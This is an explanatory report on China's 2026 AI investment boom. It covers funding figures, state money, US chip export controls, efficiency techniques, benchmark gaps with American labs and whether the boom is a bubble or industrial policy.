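These early deals rarely went to new developers of general-purpose models. None of the ten early-stage companies that raised the most worked only on large models. Six of them were building world models, which are meant to predict how physical surroundings will change and could help robots decide what to do. They raised about 9.7 billion yuan, roughly a fifth of what DeepSeek got in its first round.

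Across all industries, investors also moved toward very large and very small deals, according to CVSource. Among deals with a published value, the share above 1 billion yuan rose from 8.15 to 11.1 percent in a year, and the share below 10 million yuan rose from 9.86 to 12.85 percent. Companies in between, which had a product but were not yet among the leaders, made up a smaller share of the deals.

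### How large was the jump from 2025?

AI companies raised more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to IT Juzi. The increase is real, since the largest AI deal of the half-year was DeepSeek's first round of outside funding. The exact size of the increase is much harder to establish.

AI companies in the city of Beijing raised 28 billion yuan in 243 deals in 2025, more than 40 percent of the national total, according to 千龙网's *活力中国调研行｜北京全力打造全球人工智能创新高地* (2026). That implies a national total below 70 billion yuan for the year. IT Juzi's figure for the first half of 2026, 307.7 billion yuan, is more than four times as large. A broader definition of AI in the 2026 data probably explains part of the increase.

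The data provider PitchBook found that AI accounted for 20.5 percent of the value of Chinese venture deals in 2024, according to Crowdfund Insider's *China's AI Venture Market Continues to Consolidate around Key Sectors*. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) also found that AI's share was growing while investors chose their deals more selectively. AI's share seems to have roughly doubled in two years, although PitchBook and IT Juzi may not count the same deals.

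Some of the increase may come from how companies are labeled. The credit rating agency 中诚信国际 (2026) reports that "hard technology," a Chinese term for fields such as chips and advanced manufacturing, already received more than 60 percent of equity investment in 2025. Many robot and chip companies now describe themselves as AI companies, and investors' enthusiasm for AI gives them a reason to. Counting such a company as AI raises AI's measured share even if investors have not changed what they buy.

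#### The second half of 2026

There is no known AI share for the third quarter. The newest national figure, from October, is the total amount managed by private equity and venture funds. It reached a record of more than 16 trillion yuan, according to the funds' trade association, as reported in 智通财经's *中基协：2026年以来 股权创投基金行业管理规模创历史新高、突破16万亿元* (2026). The funds accumulated this money over many years and have invested it in all kinds of companies.

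In July 吴 predicted that AI companies would raise more than 600 billion yuan in the full year. To reach 600 billion, they would need to raise about 292 billion in the second half. DeepSeek's second round, reportedly 105.5 billion yuan, would provide more than a third of that. AI's share of investment could therefore stay high in the second half even if most AI start-ups found it harder to raise money after technology stocks fell in the autumn.

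### Did most of the money come from the state?

By several measures, the state supplies most of the money in China's investment funds. These measures differ almost as much as the totals for AI investment do, and none of them covers AI companies alone.

| Measure | State's share |
|---|---|
| New money for venture funds, 2024 | 82 percent |
| New money for private-equity funds, 2025 | Over 90 percent |
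| Money run by fund managers with state backing, first half of 2026 | 71.1 percent |
| New money for funds from state-owned investment platforms, first half of 2026 | 41 percent |

The last figure, from CVSource, seems to contradict the first two, but the state's share probably didn't halve. State-owned platforms put 141 percent more into funds than a year earlier, while total fundraising fell by about 5 percent, so their share must have grown. CVSource evidently defines state money more narrowly. It attributes another 21 percent to corporate investors, some of which are probably state-owned.

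The 71.1 percent figure has a different weakness. It is based on who manages the money, not who owns it, and these can differ, as when a state-owned manager invests private savings or a private venture firm invests a city government's money.

A "government-backed fund" could also mean a fund with only a modest amount of public money. By the end of April, Beijing's municipal AI fund had approved 6.46 billion yuan for 64 projects and attracted more than 40 billion from other investors, according to 千龙网. Counting all the money invested in those projects as state investment, rather than only the fund's own, makes the total more than seven times as large. Some of the other investors may themselves be state-owned.

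The sources of money in a single deal can differ greatly from those of funds generally. State investors eventually supplied only 2 percent of DeepSeek's first funding round, although a large state contribution had seemed likely in May, when Caixin reported that the third phase of the Big Fund had been invited to join.

That deal makes it much less likely that the state supplied most of the AI money. To reach half of IT Juzi's 307.7 billion yuan, the state would have had to provide about 60 percent of the money raised outside DeepSeek's round. That is possible, since StepFun has many state backers, China Mobile invested in Moonshot, and hundreds of smaller companies raised money from funds that depend on the state. But large private companies such as Tencent and Meituan often buy stakes directly, and figures on who finances the funds do not include those purchases.

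The Journal's claim is probably right if the association counts all the money that state-backed managers invest. If it counts only what governments and state-owned companies contributed, the state may still have supplied a majority, but the public figures are not enough to confirm it.

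## Can the money close the gap with American labs under US chip limits?

More money lets Chinese developers rent and buy more computing power, but they still cannot buy whichever American chips they want, or the machines to make equally good ones at home. Even so, by late 2026 their best models were only months behind the best American models on public sale, partly because they used chips efficiently and partly because they rented Nvidia chips outside China. A US rule made renting those chips harder in November.

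### How large is the spending gap?

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The figures cover venture capital and similar private financing for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

The Chinese figure excludes government guidance funds, share sales on the stock market, and what large technology companies spend on their own data centers and models. DeepSeek probably added nothing to the figure because it had not yet raised outside money.

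Guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or less than $8 billion a year on average. They probably invested more in the later years, but to close the gap in 2025, they would have had to invest over $270 billion that year. The American government spends much less on AI than American investors do. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in federal contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

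The investment bank CICC estimated combined private and state AI funding "in recent years" at $563 billion for the United States and $165 billion for China, according to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power*. That ratio is only 3.4 to 1, but the article does not specify the years or what CICC counted as AI.

Capital spending by large technology companies is a better guide to computing power, since much of it goes to data centers and chips. Capital Group's *Artificial Intelligence US vs. China* puts 2026 spending at $791 billion for American companies and $118 billion for Chinese companies, based on estimates from July 31, 2026. The ratio of American to Chinese spending fell slightly from 2025, but the difference grew from $368 billion to $673 billion.

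| Measure | Period | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Private investment in generative AI (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 111 |
| Capital spending by large technology companies (Capital Group) | 2025 | $425 billion | $57 billion | 7.5 |
| The same, forecast (Capital Group) | 2026 | $791 billion | $118 billion | 6.7 |
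| Private and state AI spending (CICC, in The Star) | "Recent years" | $563 billion | $165 billion | 3.4 |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. A start-up may use its investors' money to rent computers from a cloud company, which then spends it on a data center.

Later forecasts for the American companies are similar. In August, Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) put the analysts' consensus at about $800 billion, not all of it for AI. In October, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to a combined $740 billion. The Chinese forecast looks less certain, since Alibaba spent a quarter less from July to September than in the previous three months.

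Private investment also grew in both countries in 2026. By IT Juzi's broad count, Chinese AI companies raised about $46 billion in the first half of the year, nearly four times Stanford HAI's figure for all of 2025. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion in the first quarter, according to PitchBook data cited by Lee.

American developers also have far more revenue to spend. Anthropic's annual revenue reached $65 billion in July, according to investors cited in a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima carried. Z.AI's annual recurring revenue was $1 billion that month, about twice DeepSeek's.

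### What could China not buy in December 2026?

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, requires a license to send advanced AI chips to China. Until January 2026, its default was to deny applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then made a narrow exception for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, which officials now consider case by case.

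To qualify under the rule, a chip must score below 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP), which combines the speed of its calculations with their numerical precision. It must also move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data center chips are too powerful to qualify.

The exporter must also show that American customers will not wait longer for chips and that an independent American laboratory will test each shipment. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. This cap on the H200 will probably grow slowly as American buyers switch to newer chips.

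The easier review applies only to chips sent from the United States to users in China or Macau. Officials still presume they will deny a license for chips going to a Chinese company's data center in a country such as Malaysia. In guidance issued on May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licenses to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China.

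#### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could instead rent computing power from foreign owners of Nvidia chips. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this too. Exporters now need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with a "significant volume" of computing power. Officials review applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

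The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance) at one data center or across linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Fewer than 600 chips at the January rule's upper limit would reach it, far fewer than the thousands of Blackwell chips a leading developer would want for training a new model.

Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one risk future export restrictions. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. The bureau considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach prohibited users.

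#### Chipmaking tools

The United States also limits China's ability to make its own advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls on chipmaking equipment. It barred sales of 24 types of equipment and three software tools, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). American officials also added 140 Chinese companies to a trade blacklist.

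The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains. This fast memory sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data. A Chinese chipmaker that can produce a good processor still needs enough of this memory to make a competitive AI chip.

Chinese factories also lack the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. They use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, including some made by the Dutch company ASML. The proposed MATCH Act would restrict the more advanced "immersion" type of DUV machine and stop suppliers from servicing those already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). The act would give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching controls.

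Congress had not passed the bill by early December. Germany, France and four other European Union countries had opposed it, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reported that the Dutch prime minister called it "extremely unwise."

| Item | US position in early December 2026 |
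|---|---|
| Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X and weaker controlled chips, for use in China | License; case-by-case review |
| More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell | License; presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips for Chinese companies' own use abroad | License; presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips for foreign data centers that rent Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | License; case-by-case review |
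| High-bandwidth memory | Restricted in December 2024 |
| Chipmaking equipment | 24 types barred in December 2024; MATCH Act would add more |

### Why does Beijing discourage foreign chips?

Even with a license from Washington, Chinese companies may not be able to buy American chips, because Beijing wants them to buy Chinese ones. The White House AI adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a note in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). This is an American official's account from January, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese companies could buy later in the year.

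Some Chinese buyers evidently still wanted the chip. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the export control bureau had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. It cited three people with knowledge of the matter.

Beijing's preference is clearer in its reported plan to build a national data center network mostly with Chinese technology. The plan would give Huawei and other chip designers large, reliable orders, which they need to improve their products.

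Developers who need to train a model this year will usually prefer chips with mature software and a record of working in large clusters. If Beijing steers companies away from the H200, developers lose computing power now in return for better Chinese chips later.

### Why does a yuan buy less computing?

American developers can buy the newest Nvidia chips as fast as Nvidia can deliver them, but Chinese developers have to choose among options that are weaker, more expensive or legally uncertain.

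President Donald Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow licensed H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee for the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. If the seller added the whole fee to the price, the same budget would buy a fifth fewer chips.

Buyers of Chinese chips avoid the fee and the license, but the chips are less powerful. People in the industry told Graylin and colleagues in July that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. If a Chinese chip cost 60 percent as much as a foreign one and did 40 percent of the work, the same budget would buy two-thirds as much computing. Developers must also pay for the extra chips' electricity and networking, and for engineers to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

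Renting chips abroad was the main way around these problems. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers still trained their best models largely on Blackwell-class chips, which they used through foreign partners. Moonshot allegedly used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. Since November, foreign chip owners who serve Chinese developers without a license have risked losing access to future chips, so they will probably charge more to cover the risk or refuse the business.

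*China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) puts the typical pay of an AI engineer in China at about 402,000 yuan ($57,000) a year, far below American salaries. Chinese data centers also benefit from cheap electricity, discounted land and local subsidies. The same money therefore buys more engineering in China than in the US, but developers can't easily use engineers to make up for chips they are unable to get.

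Researchers at Alibaba, Z.AI and other leading Chinese developers told the Journal that they often get a fifth as many high-end chips as their peers at OpenAI and Google. This is a rough comparison of the chips available to researchers, not of the total each company owns, but it is consistent with the difference in capital spending. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also said in May that the most critical gap with American companies was in chips, not people.

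### Huawei's clusters and the state's chipmakers

Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which it first showed in Shanghai in July 2026, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips so they behave more like one large computer. Fast connections matter because chips training a model must constantly exchange results, and they sit idle while waiting for data.

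Graylin called this approach expensive but workable for training. It does less to reduce the cost of answering customers' questions, because a developer still has to pay for many weak chips and the power to run them. The full system fills 160 cabinets and was not due until the fourth quarter of 2026.

Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, expected the first users to be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud companies, telecom operators and laboratories that need all-Chinese equipment. Z.AI had trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips, so serious training on them is possible. But Triolo thought Moonshot would keep its most important training on Nvidia chips as long as it could get them, and would probably move other work, such as answering users' requests, to Huawei chips first.

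State money, notably from the Big Fund, supports the factories that make these chips. Triolo expected the chipmaker SMIC to expand its advanced production in Shanghai and the government to help decide which chip designers get the new capacity. The memory maker CXMT planned to use money from its share sale to expand, including in high-bandwidth memory.

A large amount of state money could make the most difference in chipmaking, because private investors may be unwilling to wait for a chip factory to pay off. But money cannot quickly replace the missing tools. Chinese contacts told Graylin that a usable Chinese EUV machine was about five years away. Graylin also cites US Congress projections that China will not make a chip as good as the H200 until 2028, and by then American chips will have improved too.

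### Two ways to do more with fewer chips

#### Mixture of experts

An ordinary "dense" language model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into separate parts called experts. A small component called a router picks a few experts for each token, and the rest go unused.

Suppose a model has 64 experts with 1 billion parameters each, plus 4 billion that it uses for every token, for a total of 68 billion. If the router picks four experts for each token, only 8 billion parameters are active, so processing a token takes roughly an eighth as much calculation as in a dense model of the same size.

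The Journal compared the router to a head chef who sends a spaghetti order to the Italian cook. The comparison is helpful, but the router chooses experts for each token in many layers of the model, and an expert rarely corresponds to a subject such as cooking or law.

The method reduces calculation, but the example model still needs enough memory for all 68 billion parameters, because it may use any of the experts for the next token. Spreading the experts over many chips also means moving more data between the chips, so the fast connections in Huawei's cluster are especially valuable for these models.

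#### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model uses to generate text. To refer back to the conversation as it writes each word, a language model normally stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. In a long conversation, these lists can take up more memory than a single chip has.

DeepSeek's method stores one short, compressed list instead, and the model learns in training how to use it. Without this compression, a model might have 50 layers, each with 32 "attention heads," the parts that draw on earlier text. If each head uses 128 numbers for a key and 128 for a value, the model stores 8,192 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, a 100,000-token conversation takes up about 82 gigabytes.

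If the compressed list has 512 numbers, the same conversation needs about 5 gigabytes, a sixteenth as much. (Real versions also store a little information about word order.) A server with 164 gigabytes of free memory could hold 32 such conversations at once instead of two. This is particularly useful in China, where the US restrictions make high-bandwidth memory scarce.

Moonshot uses both methods, but American developers can use them too because DeepSeek published its work. Mark Casey, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, said many leading labs now use DeepSeek's techniques for making mixture of experts more efficient. A published method helps a developer make do with few chips, but it also helps a competitor that has five times as many.

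### How far behind were Chinese models in late 2026?

Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one as of March 2026. In May 2023 the gap was 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The gap has clearly narrowed, though the two figures may not measure the same thing, since the earlier one is in percentage points and the later one is a percentage.

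On Artificial Analysis's more recent index, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late October. Less than four weeks later, new American models held the top three places: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

On this index, the best Chinese model was about one American release behind. That fits the estimate of industry leaders in both countries, who told the Journal in August that the gap was a matter of months.

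The true gap is probably larger, because the index compares models that testers can readily use. American companies also have models that they offer only to selected partners, such as Anthropic's Mythos line, or have not released. An index that averages many tests can hide a large difference in one skill. Winnie Kwan, another portfolio manager at Capital Group, expects companies to keep paying for the best model where an edge of 10 to 15 percent matters and to use cheaper Chinese models for other work.

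### Does efficiency make up for fewer chips?

Ngai and Leung argue that Chinese companies often get more from each unit of capital, and they cite DeepSeek's claim that it trained its famous model for only $6 million. The best evidence of this efficiency is the small gap between Chinese and American models. If models improved in proportion to spending, Chinese models would be far worse than they are.

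That figure understates what the model cost to develop because it covers the final training run but excludes the earlier research and experiments. Chinese developers are also in a price war, so their low prices don't prove that their costs are low. Casey adds that a Chinese model may need more tokens to complete a task accurately, which would reduce the saving.

Some of the apparent efficiency also has other sources. Developers that trained on rented Blackwell chips had better equipment than the export rules were meant to allow. Distillation, where it occurred, let developers benefit from research that American companies had paid for. Neither is evidence that a developer could do as well with Chinese chips alone.

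Laila Khawaja, an analyst at Gavekal Technologies, argues that scarcity matters more for exploratory research. She told the Journal that American companies, with better chips and more willingness to spend, do much more of the research that could lead to a major advance. Chinese companies, she said, take cost efficiency "to the extreme."

A simple calculation supports her. Suppose an American developer has 100 units of computing power and a Chinese one has 20, and each uses 15 units to train a new model with the same efficient methods. The two models may be equally good, but the American developer has 85 units left for experiments and the Chinese one has five. A fivefold difference in total computing power becomes a seventeenfold difference in computing power for experiments.

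A chip shortage can also lead to new ideas. DeepSeek developed its attention method while it was short of chips, and a shortage encourages research into models that need less computing power to run. Developers short of chips are less likely to use a large share of them to test an idea that will probably fail.

The shortage also limits how many customers a developer can serve, as Moonshot found after it released Kimi K3. AI agents will make this worse because they may work for hours on one task. Lee doubts that efficiency can indefinitely make up for the difference in spending.

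Graylin concluded in July that export controls had hurt Chinese developers, but that further tightening would achieve less and less because the developers had learned to adapt. The November rule is a strong test of that prediction because it restricts the adaptation that mattered most for training the best models. If the rule works as intended, Chinese developers will need more licensed H200s or more Huawei chips, both of which are in limited supply.

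In the short run, extra funding helps individual companies more than it helps the country. DeepSeek, for example, can now outbid smaller developers for the available chips. But if every developer raises more money while the supply of chips stays the same, they will mostly pay higher prices for the same amount of computing.

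## Is the boom a bubble, an industrial policy, or both?

The boom was both a bubble and an industrial policy. In mid-2026 investors paid prices for Chinese AI companies that their revenue could not justify, partly because Beijing had made clear that it wanted money to go into AI. After the autumn crash it is hard to argue that those prices were reasonable. People still disagree about whether the money bought China something lasting, who pays for the losses, and whether customers will ever spend enough on AI to support the industry.

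### Four readings of the boom

Chinese investors compare the market to a children's game called "beat the drum, pass the flower." Players hand a flower around while someone drums, and whoever holds it when the drumming stops loses. A venture capitalist told Wang that investors were playing this game with overvalued AI companies. An investor playing this way can buy into a company without believing it is worth its price, as long as they expect someone else to pay more soon.

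Share prices support the view that this was a bubble. *'Big Short' 2.0?* (Wu, 2026) reported that Chinese AI stocks rose 65 percent in the first half of 2026. At its high, the STAR 50, an index of leading AI and chip companies in Shanghai, traded at nearly 250 times past earnings. It then fell 40 percent in less than four months, according to AsiaOne's *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). In late October it still traded at about 100 times earnings, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq 100. The fall in prices alone would have lowered the multiple only to about 150, so the companies' profits had probably grown too, though much more slowly than prices had risen.

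People who see a bubble also cite the roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that closed or deregistered in two years, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because most of them probably never raised venture capital. IT Juzi counted 1,203 AI funding deals in the first half of 2026, and even at that pace there would be fewer than 5,000 in two years. The number of closures also means little without the number of AI companies that opened in the same period.

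Wang accepts much of this evidence but argues that it mostly reflects industrial policy. The state directs money to an industry faster than the industry can use it, too many companies enter, and they cut prices until most fail. Investors lose money, but businesses throughout China get cheap AI, and the survivors can compete abroad. In The Wire China, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang likewise warns against dismissing state stakes in AI companies as inefficient.

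Officials can use this argument to excuse almost any amount of waste, because they can describe a failed investment as a cost of building an industry whether or not it helped to build one. The argument is convincing only if the surviving companies eventually become profitable without state support.

A July 2026 commentary in Caixin Global argues that China was investing too little in AI, which is nearly the opposite of the bubble view. A developer captures only part of the value its models create, so private investors will turn down some projects that would benefit the country. Suppose a data center costs 100 million yuan and earns its owner 90 million, while its customers gain another 40 million in saved time. The owner would lose 10 million yuan by building it, even though China as a whole would gain 30 million.

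In the United States, according to the commentary, overexcited stock investors make up the difference, but China has no such market and must use state funds and bank loans instead, accepting some duplicated projects because falling behind would be worse. The commentary describes Chinese markets as subdued, yet the STAR 50 trades at nearly 250 times earnings. Still, a high share price pays for a data center only if a company sells new shares, so China could have had both overpriced stocks and too little computing.

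The argument is more useful for explaining why the state should invest than for deciding where. Part of the extra benefit that the Chinese state pays for also goes to foreigners, because when a Chinese developer releases an open-weight model, companies in other countries can use it for free.

Some investors concede there is a bubble but call it healthy. In Hu's September article, Yuan Bing, chairman of TCL Capital, said a bubble in a new industry is a sign of life. Benjamin Zhou of Jinqiu Capital said some of his companies were pursuing two or three funding rounds at once although their businesses had changed little. He thought this could be healthy too, because the money helps the industry develop and rewards early investors.

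Both men have a reason to view rising prices favorably, because their firms profit when later investors pay more. They may still be right that excess money pays for experiments that careful investors would refuse to fund. But even if a bubble helps the industry and investors who sell early, it can badly hurt those who buy late.

### How 20-year money turns into a five-year deadline

Beijing wants its funds to provide "patient capital," money that can wait many years for research to pay off. The national funds nominally have 15 to 20 years. Wang explains how companies nevertheless come under pressure to deliver within three to five:

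1. A national fund's money passes through regional funds to smaller ones, which private venture firms usually run.
2. Local officials influence many of these investments. They change posts every three to five years and want results before their next review. A factory that opens in year three helps an official's career, while a breakthrough in year 12 helps a successor.
3. Officials therefore often require a company to put some of the money back into the local economy. To comply, the company may spend on visible short-term projects instead of long-term research.
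4. The venture firm has its own backers to repay, and Chinese funds have shorter lives than Western ones. Because it cannot count on a stock listing, it asks for a redemption clause. This makes the company buy back the firm's stake with interest if it misses a listing date, a valuation or a revenue target.
5. Once the company misses the target, guidance from China's Supreme People's Court gives the investor six months to use the clause. An investor who waits could lose the right, or find that others have already taken the company's cash.

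Suppose a venture firm invests 100 million yuan in a robot maker that promises to list within four years or repay the money with 8 percent simple annual interest. If the company misses the date, it owes 132 million yuan. It has probably spent most of the 100 million developing its robot, so it could go bankrupt with a good product simply because the stock exchange was slow to approve its listing.

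More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain such a clause, and in about two-thirds of those the founder is personally liable, so more than half of all deals put the founder's own property at risk. Some funds have pursued founders' assets, and founders who cannot pay have ended up on a national blacklist of debtors.

The best-known companies can avoid some of this pressure, but less famous start-ups have to accept the terms investors offer. DeepSeek dictated its terms, though even Moonshot had given investors the right to sell back their stakes.

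Wang seems to overstate the case for 2026 in concluding that the structure of government funding, rather than investors' mood, is the main cause of the rush. Cong Yonggang of Fosun Capital, a private investor, told Hu that companies now sometimes name a price and give him three or seven days to sign. Investors who accept such terms are eager, not just following the state's rules. The fund structure better explains why money comes with short deadlines than why prices rose so high.

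### Why companies crowd into the same fields

When Beijing names a priority industry, provinces and cities adjust their funds to match. Private investors follow because they expect state money to join them, and founders start companies in the fields where money is easiest to raise. Backing a favored industry is also the safe choice for local officials, because if a company fails, they were at least following national policy.

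The pattern has already appeared twice in AI. By mid-2023, after the success of ChatGPT, China had at least 130 large language models, about 40 percent of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. The industry ministry published guidelines for humanoid robots in November 2023, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. Start-ups that combine AI with robots and other machines raised about 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in the first nine months of 2025.

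Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, called the rush to build language models a significant waste of resources, especially computing power. A partner at the investment firm Qianchuang Capital told Reuters that enthusiasm for technology stocks had been "a serious drain" on other sectors, according to AsiaOne.

Beijing has tried to restrain the competition, which Chinese commentators call "involution," meaning that everyone works harder for less. President Xi Jinping called for an end to "disorderly" price cutting, and the government drafted a ban on selling below cost. The planning ministry told local governments not to copy one another's projects. Wang found that these efforts had achieved little by August 2026 and that many observers doubted the state would go further, since low prices help spread AI through the economy.

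### Idle data centers and cheap models

Data centers are the clearest case of overbuilding. China had proposals for more than 500 new ones in 2023 and 2024. A national plan was supposed to move heavy computing to western provinces with cheap electricity, but many of the projects were elsewhere. Many centers have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, according to Wang, and investors have abandoned more than 100 projects. At 25 percent of capacity, a center's fixed cost per hour of computing is four times what it would be at full capacity.

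Yet the leading developers could not get enough computing power in 2026. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends*, reports that a shortage held back Z.AI's growth until it raised more money. Developers need large numbers of fast chips that work together, and a half-empty building with older chips is a poor substitute, so China had a surplus of one kind of computing and a shortage of another. This counts against the simplest account of a bubble, in which there is too much of everything, and against the idea that more state spending alone will fix a shortage.

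Some domestic capacity is becoming useful. In August, TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported that Z.AI was adding more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips.

The crowded race to build language models also cut the price of using them through other software by more than 90 percent. Meanwhile, China's public clouds handled 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024, so monthly use rose almost tenfold. If prices had fallen by 90 percent over the same period, the companies would have done almost ten times the work for about the same revenue. Some of the price cuts came earlier, so revenue probably grew, but the calculation shows how AI use can spread quickly without making the companies much money.

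DeepSeek then announced price increases in August 2026, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek to increase prices for AI services* (2026). *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reports that other leading developers were also moving away from the price war and beginning to charge for commercial licenses.

The price increases are a good sign for the companies, since a developer would struggle to raise prices if its competitors had plenty of spare computing capacity and wanted its customers. But the increases may reflect the shortage of chips more than how much customers value the models. If so, prices could fall again once developers have more capacity to sell.

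### Will AI follow electric cars?

Wang's main precedent is electric vehicles. About 500 Chinese ventures entered the business between 2015 and 2019, drawn by subsidies, tax breaks and easy production licenses. Beijing began withdrawing the subsidies in 2020, and about 400 of the companies closed. A price war left the survivors with very low costs. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD sold 2.26 million battery-powered cars, 38 percent more than Tesla, and exported more than a million vehicles.

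China's electric-car boom is only a partly encouraging precedent for AI. BYD, its biggest winner, was already making electric cars before 2015 and so did not come from the wave of new ventures, though it probably benefited from the suppliers and customers that the boom created. If AI follows the same path, the winners could be Alibaba or Tencent rather than the start-ups. The shakeout in cars is also unfinished, and analysts expect only 15 of the remaining 129 electric and hybrid brands to be financially viable by 2030.

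Besides financing carmakers, the state paid people to buy electric cars, supported charging stations and made license plates easier to get, according to *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, a study for the US Chamber of Commerce (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026). The state is now trying to create demand for AI in a similar way.

| | Electric vehicles | AI |
|---|---|---|
| New entrants | About 500 ventures, 2015 to 2019 | At least 130 language models by mid-2023; over 150 humanoid robot makers within two years of the 2023 guidelines |
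| State support for demand | Purchase subsidies, charging stations, easier license plates | Government and state-company contracts; preference for Chinese products |
| Scarce input | Batteries, which China makes in huge numbers | Advanced chips, which the US restricts |
| Main foreign markets | Europe, Latin America and Southeast Asia for BYD | Over 70 percent of MiniMax's 2025 revenue came from abroad |

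The chip supply may be the most important difference between the car and AI industries. Each new carmaker gave battery and parts makers another customer, and as these suppliers built more factories, parts became cheaper. A new AI developer competes with existing ones for a limited supply of chips, which can make computing more expensive.

Models also become outdated quickly. Kimi K3 overtook Z.AI's GLM-5.2 after a month, while a successful car can sell for years. Suppose a developer spends 500 million yuan to train a model. To recover that money, the developer has to earn about 21 million yuan a month beyond the model's running costs if customers stay for two years, or about 83 million if they leave after six months.

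Selling more does not necessarily make up for low prices. An extra user costs a social network almost nothing, but every AI answer uses chips and electricity, so a developer that charges less than its answers cost to produce loses more money as it grows. If its model is open-weight, anyone with enough chips can also run it and sell access, which limits what the developer can charge unless it restricts commercial use.

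#### Selling abroad

Chinese developers have good reasons to look for customers abroad. Red Xiao, the founder of Manus, said foreigners may pay up to five times as much for software as Chinese users. In February 2026 Chinese models for the first time handled more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers use many companies' models. In March Chinese models accounted for about 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, although downloads bring the developers no money directly.

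BYD's exports went mainly to Europe, Latin America and Southeast Asia, so an exporter can succeed without the US market. But foreign governments could restrict Chinese AI before it is well established there. Wang recommends this to governments that want to slow the industry, because overcapacity at home makes Chinese companies depend on foreign customers.

China's sales of AI equipment were real, but one foreign government could take away a large part of the market. InnoLight, a Chinese maker of optical parts for data centers, earned nearly 95 percent of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026, according to Lee. By late October, its shares had fallen about 60 percent from their summer high, partly because the US government was moving toward barring it from supplying American data centers.

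Companies may have more success selling AI inside other products. More than 20 Chinese carmakers have announced plans to build large models into their vehicles, and the country's main phone makers already use them. Boullenois and colleagues suggest that these products could carry Chinese AI into countries that restrict Chinese software. The developers would then share the revenue with manufacturers, which are already fighting price wars of their own.

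### What the losses buy

When an AI company fails, its chips lose value and its models soon become outdated, but its engineers can move to other companies and its published research remains available. Because Chinese AI developers publish so much, their failures may leave more for others to use than failures in industries where companies keep their methods secret.

Still, 130 companies that train similar models do not learn 130 times as much as one. China could probably have had most of the benefit with far fewer developers. Some duplication was useful because nobody knew in 2023 which developers would succeed, but that uncertainty does not justify the data centers that found no customers.

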